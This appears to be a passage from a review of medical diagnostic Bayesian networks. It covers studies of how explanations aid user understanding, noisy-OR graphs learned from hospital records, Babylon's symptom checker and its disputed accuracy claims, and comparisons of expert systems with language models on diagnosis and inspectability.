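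Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, showed 124 people the same kind of argument, from a car insurance network, and analysed 88 responses. Most of the 88 said the explanation helped them understand and increased their trust. But everyone saw the prediction first without an explanation and then with one, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers had excluded people who did poorly on an introductory quiz. The introduction also didn't cover explaining away, because it might be too difficult for the public.

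*BayesInsights* (2026) still reports users' opinions of a network about software delivery at Bloomberg, the financial information company. After trying the network in 45-minute sessions, 70.9% of respondents expressed confidence in its outputs. Several also wanted to see how strong each influence was and how certain that estimate was, so they were confident without information they would need to judge the answer.

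Nyberg and colleagues tested comprehension directly, which makes their study the most informative of the recent ones. They taught 124 people in Britain the basics and randomly assigned them to receive verbal explanations, coloured and animated diagrams, both, or neither. The participants then answered multiple-choice questions about two small invented networks.

For questions about what a finding contributed, the odds of a correct answer were 13.5 times higher with both kinds of explanation than with neither. For questions about two causes of one effect, where explaining away occurs, the odds were 5.2 times higher, which is encouraging because people usually find such cases hard. But the verbal explanations often contained the answer almost word for word. If the text said that a finding "greatly increases" the probability, a participant only had to find that sentence and choose the same phrase.

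Three of the questions asked what would happen if another fact became known, such as that someone had eaten an ice cream sold at the beach. Participants had to combine the explanation with what they knew of the network, and none of the explanations made a detectable difference. Three questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the contrast with the other questions suggests that people can read an explanation of one answer correctly without being able to predict how a new fact would change that answer.

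Usability scores averaged 57 to 60 out of 100 with explanations and 50 without. Participants who answered more questions correctly tended to rate usability higher, although they had not been told how many they got right. In this study, liking the display was therefore at least loosely related to understanding it.

### What a doctor could catch

These studies do not show whether explanations help users catch a network's mistakes. Kyrimi and colleagues, like Suermondt and Cooper, used only cases that the network had got right. The diseases in Nyberg's study were fictional, so participants could not use medical knowledge to challenge an answer.

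Causal graphs may resemble the way clinicians already think, which would help doctors notice medical errors in a network's reasoning. Babakov's study offers some support for this even among laypeople. After a short introduction, 84% of participants correctly identified the direction of the arrow between smoking and lung cancer, and 85% knew that evidence can travel against the arrows. Users in Babakov's and Kyrimi's studies also raised good questions for an audit. Some of Babakov's participants noticed that the text described the probabilities changing step by step while the diagram showed only the final ones, and others asked where the starting probabilities had come from. One of Kyrimi's clinicians asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level and only partial support at the third.

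The opposing view is that showing people probabilities doesn't enable them to reason with those probabilities. Hink and Woods, in *How Humans Process Uncertain Knowledge*, listed many such failings for builders of early expert systems, and medical training doesn't seem to remove them. In the survey reported in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, 78.1% of physicians judged that a sequence of two steps was more likely to succeed than at least one of the steps alone, which is impossible. Better displays can help with simple problems. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports gains from diagrams that show counts of patients, but a tree with a branch for every combination of QMR-DT's diseases would be as unmanageable as the full table.

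Both views seem right about different parts of the job. A doctor can readily judge whether one disease causes another, but not whether thirty findings justify a probability of 0.99. This matters for the design of an explanation. QMR-DT had no arrow from a narrowed mitral valve to secondary pulmonary hypertension, yet a list of the findings that favoured primary pulmonary hypertension would probably have looked sensible.

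A more useful explanation would have been that the narrowed valve did not raise the probability of secondary pulmonary hypertension in the network. Most cardiologists would see at once that this was wrong. INSITE could explain why evidence had not affected a variable, but only if the doctor knew which variable to ask about.

### Explaining an approximate answer

All of this assumes that the program has calculated the network's answer correctly. QMR-DT usually estimated it by random sampling, which took an average of 94 minutes per case. Removing 38 findings one at a time, with a fresh run for each, would take about two and a half days.

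The differences would also include sampling error. If each run has a standard error of 0.03, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.04, so a finding that changes the probability by 0.03 could easily appear to have no effect or the opposite effect. The program could reduce this noise by reusing the same invented patients for every calculation. But if the original run missed an important combination of diseases, every comparison would miss it too, and the reasons in the explanation would be consistent even though the answer was wrong.

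Jaakkola and Jordan's variational method raises a different problem, because its approximations give each disease a separate factor. An explanation based on those factors would describe the calculation accurately but misrepresent the network, because it would show a finding supporting diseases A and B independently and leave out the competition between them.

Some explanations are themselves approximations. The verbal arguments of Sevilla and colleagues imitate loopy belief propagation, which never converged on QMR-DT. On seven networks with 5 to 37 nodes, the probabilities implied by the arguments differed from loopy belief propagation's results by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, and the arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. The answers ranked very similarly under both methods, with correlations of at least 0.92. The arguments are a reasonable guide to which way the evidence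 points, but an average error of 0.1 is too large if a treatment depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.3.

Comparing two specific combinations of diseases avoids most of these difficulties. In the example with one finding, "A alone" is about 13 times as probable as "B alone". This ratio can be calculated exactly from the two priors, the two links and the leak, and a doctor can check it. In QMR-DT the same comparison would need one factor for each finding, however many other diseases the network contained. Henrion's TopN already calculated such ratios during its search. A doctor could see from the ratio why the program ranked one explanation of the patient's illness above another, though a third combination that the search never reached might be more probable than either.

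## Larger networks on the same design

Companies and universities kept building noisy-OR networks of diseases and findings long after QMR-DT. By then hospitals kept electronic records, so a program could learn the link probabilities from those records instead of from experts. Some of the largest networks belonged to companies, which had commercial reasons not to publish the probabilities.

QMR-DT itself had become hard to check. In *Variational hybridization and transformation for large inaccurate noisy-or networks*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2016) call it proprietary and unavailable. Researchers could get an anonymized copy, but it lacked disease and finding names, and its link probabilities were random.

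### Baidu's plan for 40,000 conditions

Xie and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, worked on a chatbot that would diagnose users from their symptoms. They planned a network of about 40,000 conditions, 75 times as many as QMR-DT, and report that more than 50 licensed doctors had assessed it. They preferred a Bayesian network to a purely data-driven method because its results are easier to trace and debug. Medical records also contain too few cases of some rare diseases for a model to learn from. For example, Caroli disease, a malformation of the bile ducts, has fewer than 250 recorded cases worldwide.

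The finished part was much smaller. It covered maternal and infant care, with 665 diseases, 1,276 findings and 10,552 links, about a quarter as many links as QMR-DT. The team compiled it from medical reference sources, and experts then amended it. At the two to four weeks that each QMR profile took, 50 doctors would have needed at least three decades to cover all 40,000 conditions, so the full network would have required a much quicker method.

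To test their algorithm's speed at full size, the team generated an artificial network with 40,000 diseases and 384 million links. Each disease caused an average of 9,600 findings, compared with 16 in the real network. The test showed that the algorithm could run on a network that large, but not whether it could diagnose patients accurately.

Like Jaakkola and Jordan's, the algorithm combined exact and variational inference, but it did the variational part first so that it could reuse much of that computation for later patients. The team tested it on the maternal and infant network with invented cases that included some misleading symptoms. They also scrambled the priors, because even experts can misjudge a prior by a factor of ten.

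With some of the scrambled priors, the approximation chose the experts' diagnosis more often than the exact calculation did. This can happen because an approximation's errors may happen to offset the errors in the priors, which an exact calculation carries through to its results. A program can therefore do well on cases without calculating its network's probabilities correctly.

Outsiders could not check this network because Xie and colleagues published only its size, not its links. Complexity was not the obstacle, since the test cases had about eight positive findings each, which Quickscore can handle with 256 terms. Xie and colleagues explain the omission by saying that they had submitted the paper anonymously, but the version that names them and Baidu also leaves out the details.

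### Learning the links from emergency records

In *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records* (2017), Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues drew their data from 273,174 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. A program searched the notes and diagnosis codes for 156 diseases and 491 symptoms, skipping negated phrases such as "no fever". It then found the noisy-OR probabilities that best fitted the records.

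Noisy-OR has an advantage over simpler methods because it models all the diseases in a record together. Shingles and bone loss are both common in old age, and a simple Bayes model that handled one disease at a time wrongly suggested bone loss as a symptom of shingles. Noisy-OR can attribute the bone loss to another disease in the record.

Physicians then judged the arrows without knowing which method had suggested them, and they accepted a symptom even if the disease rarely caused it. When the noisy-OR graph was large enough to include 60% of the accepted symptoms, 85% of its arrows were correct. One physician rated all the arrows, and a second rated those for 15 diseases and largely agreed.

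Rotmensch and colleagues also compared the graph with one that Google's experts had curated for web searches. When the noisy-OR graph included half the symptoms in the reference, 23% of its arrows were correct according to Google's graph, compared with 87% according to the physicians. Google's graph left out many real symptoms.

The physicians rated only the links, and the study didn't test the graph's diagnoses on patients. But Rotmensch and colleagues published the whole graph, including the probabilities for every link, so anyone can inspect them, and some are plainly medically wrong.

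| Disease | Finding | Link probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bell's palsy | Numbness | 0.308 |
| Bell's palsy | Facial paralysis | 0.071 |
| Aphasia | Problems with coordination | 0.318 |
| Aphasia | Difficulty speaking | 0.034 |
| Appendicitis | Pain | 0.881 |
| Appendicitis | Abdominal pain | 0.361 |

Because Bell's palsy is a paralysis of the face, far more than 7% of patients with it must have facial paralysis. Doctors who have written "Bell's palsy" probably see no need to write "facial paralysis" as well. The link probabilities therefore measure what staff write down rather than what patients have. In a diagnostic program that used these probabilities, a normal face would hardly count against Bell's palsy, since it would multiply the odds by 0.93.

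Most clinicians would spot this within seconds of seeing the list. They might also notice missing links. Lyme disease often causes a bull's-eye rash, but staff wrote the term in so many ways that the program found fewer than ten mentions and dropped it. In all, 34% of the symptoms in Google's graph had too few mentions to be included. Privacy law kept the patient records closed, so outsiders couldn't recount the cases behind a number they disputed.

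Chen, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Extracting Medical Knowledge from EHRs*, found that the learned graph did worse on diseases whose patients tended to have several others. Patients with obesity, for example, had an average of 4.3 recorded diseases, and the graph got most of obesity's symptoms wrong. A graph learned only from patients aged 85 and over scored about half as well as the full one. Adding notes from the rest of the hospital, 7.4 million in all, didn't improve the results, and neither did more flexible statistical models. Chen and colleagues judged the results against Google's graph, so some of these apparent errors may be gaps in Google's graph.

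### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, a London company, ran a chatbot that told patients what might be wrong and how urgently they needed care. The chatbot's network had a third layer, risk factors, above the diseases, so smoking could raise the probability of a heart attack. QMR-DT had treated smoking as an effect of a heart attack. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020) say that the priors came mainly from epidemiological data and the link probabilities from several medical experts.

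In June 2018 the company announced that its program could diagnose as well as doctors. The claim rested partly on a test with 100 written cases, in which general practitioners played the patients. The program listed the correct disease in 80.0% of cases, while seven doctors did so in an average of 83.9%. Of the diseases the program listed, 44.4% were correct, compared with 43.6% for the doctors.

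Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, noticed that one doctor had done far worse than the others and seen more cases. Without that doctor, the doctors' averages in Baker's figures rise to 87.3% and 44.7%, so they lead on both measures, though narrowly on the second. Babylon replied that its program would still have performed much like two of the remaining doctors (Digital Health, *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’*, 2018). The article also reports that Coiera and two colleagues concluded in a letter to *The Lancet* that the program might perform "significantly worse" than doctors in realistic use.

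Coiera also objected that all the cases involved diseases the network covered, which was also true of INTERNIST-1's 19 cases. On 30 cases from an earlier study, also limited to diseases it covered, Babylon's program put the correct disease in its top three 96.7% of the time. MedCity News reports a later comparison in which it scored 32%, against 82% for general practitioners. Ada Health, a competitor, paid for that study and came first among the apps, so neither figure is a neutral estimate.

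Babylon hadn't disclosed how it had tuned the network's priors, and Coiera also wanted the company to release its models so that others could validate them. Baker and colleagues say that the network can be "internally audited", and Babylon's chief scientist told Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* that the company's clinicians and engineers could "look under the hood". Both statements are believable, but they describe inspection by people who worked for Babylon.

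Outsiders could only test the chatbot by comparing its answers. Undark reports that an anonymous NHS consultant entered the case of a 59-year-old female smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, and the chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack. When the consultant changed only the patient's sex to male, it added serious heart problems and advised emergency care.

The difference could have come from a low prior for heart disease in women, a weak link, or an error in the approximate calculation. It could also have come from the display rule, which used both probability and severity to decide which diseases to show. Someone with access to the network could have found the cause quickly, but the consultant who noticed the potentially dangerous answer had no way to do so.

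### Ranking diseases by what they explain

Babylon's researchers later changed how the program ranked diseases. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argue that a disease can be likely even if it is unrelated to the patient's symptoms. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. The patient may well have emphysema, a chronic lung disease, but the symptoms suggest angina.

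Suppose 40% of such patients have emphysema, which causes chest pain with a probability of 0.02, and 2% have angina, which causes it with a probability of 0.6. The leak is 0.01. For a patient with chest pain, the network gives these results:

| Disease | Probability that the patient has it | Probability that it would produce the pain by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Angina | 0.41 | 0.40 |

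The usual ranking uses the first column of probabilities and puts emphysema on top, while the new ranking uses the second and puts angina on top. When there are several symptoms, the program adds up the second kind of probability to get the number of symptoms the disease would be expected to produce alone. Richens and colleagues also tried counting the symptoms that would disappear if the disease were cured, and got almost identical results.

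They tested the rankings on 1,671 written cases and compared the results with those of 44 doctors, each of whom diagnosed at least 50 of the cases. For every case, the program produced a list as long as the doctor's. On average, the doctors' lists included the correct disease 71.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the program using the usual ranking and 77.3% using the new one. With the new ranking, the program placed in the top quarter of the doctors.

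This is a substantial gain, and it required no change to the network's arrows or probabilities. An auditor who had approved the whole network would have had no reason to expect it. The gain may be smaller in a clinic, because about a third of the cases involved diseases that were rare or rarer, and the new ranking moved the correct disease up in 33% of the very rare cases but only 15% of the very common ones. The new ranking also relies more heavily on the noisy-OR assumption being true. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that patient data alone generally can't establish what would have happened without a disease, so doctors would have to defend that assumption on medical grounds.

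The paper originally stated that its data were not public, partly because they included "proprietary models". A replacement data file soon removed "sensitive intellectual property", according to a *Publisher Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020). An *Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021) then made code and data available online and disclosed that all three authors worked for Babylon, although the original had declared no competing interests. To see the complete cases, researchers still had to apply to the company, sign a non-disclosure agreement and use its intranet. Babylon later filed for bankruptcy for two of its US subsidiaries, according to Digital Health.

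### Accuracy and inspection today

The best language models have recently become more accurate at diagnosing patients than the diagnostic networks researchers have compared them with. But a doctor can inspect much less of how a language model reaches an answer.

Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues tested DXplain in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025). DXplain was one of the four programs that Berner and colleagues compared in 1994. Staff at Massachusetts General Hospital have maintained it since the 1980s, and it now has over 2,680 disease profiles. It scores diseases with rough probabilities, an approach similar to QMR's, but it isn't a Bayesian network. The researchers, who included DXplain's developers, used the 36 difficult cases on which Friedman and colleagues had tested physicians with QMR and Iliad.

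With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis among its top 25 in 26 cases, GPT-4 in 23 and Gemini 1.5 in 21. None of the differences was statistically significant, and both language models were early 2024 versions. DXplain also required more work from physicians, who had to pick out the findings and translate them into its vocabulary, whereas the language models received the case as written.

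DXplain's advantage was that its developers could find out why it failed. It missed one case of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of blood proteins, because the disease's profile lacked an abnormal antibody that the patient had. It missed a torn aorta because the knowledge base counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against that diagnosis. An editor can correct either entry and run the case again. Feldman and colleagues note that a language model may give different answers to the same case and typically doesn't provide the reasoning behind them.

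By late 2026 language models were well ahead. In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fairly lightweight model, to build three-layer noisy-OR networks. The model chose the arrows from medical websites and estimated the probabilities itself. The researchers tested the networks alone and together with language models that interviewed simulated patients. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct.

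| Program | Synthetic patients, 49 diseases | Patients based on hospital notes, 17 lung-related diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B, a small language model | 37% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B with the network | 48% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with the network | 67% | 64% |

The networks clearly helped the small model but made little difference to Gemini. Gemini alone diagnosed far better than the networks did, even though it had supplied their numbers, so the networks evidently lacked much of what it can use in a diagnosis. The networks assumed one disease per patient and gave every symptom the same leak, 0.001, although equal leaks had badly damaged QMR-DT's rankings. The comparison is loose because the networks received the findings directly, while Gemini had to ask for them. Gemini had also been used to screen the hospital cases.

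As with DXplain, Saley and colleagues could examine the networks' faults. The probabilities were much too extreme, and correcting them for the synthetic patients meant reducing odds of 100,000 to 1 between two diseases to about 10 to 1. They also replaced parts of that network with parts from one built on a million synthetic cases. Better arrows helped much more than better probabilities. With every part replaced, Qwen3 8B was right 63% of the time, still less often than Gemini alone.

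A doctor can read every arrow and probability in a network like this if its owner publishes them. Gemini, a language model, has no such list of links. Language models can give reasons in words, but *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) warns that their output may be convincing even when the details of the case don't support the reasoning. The doctor can check those reasons against the patient's record, but can't tell from them how the model reached the diagnosis.
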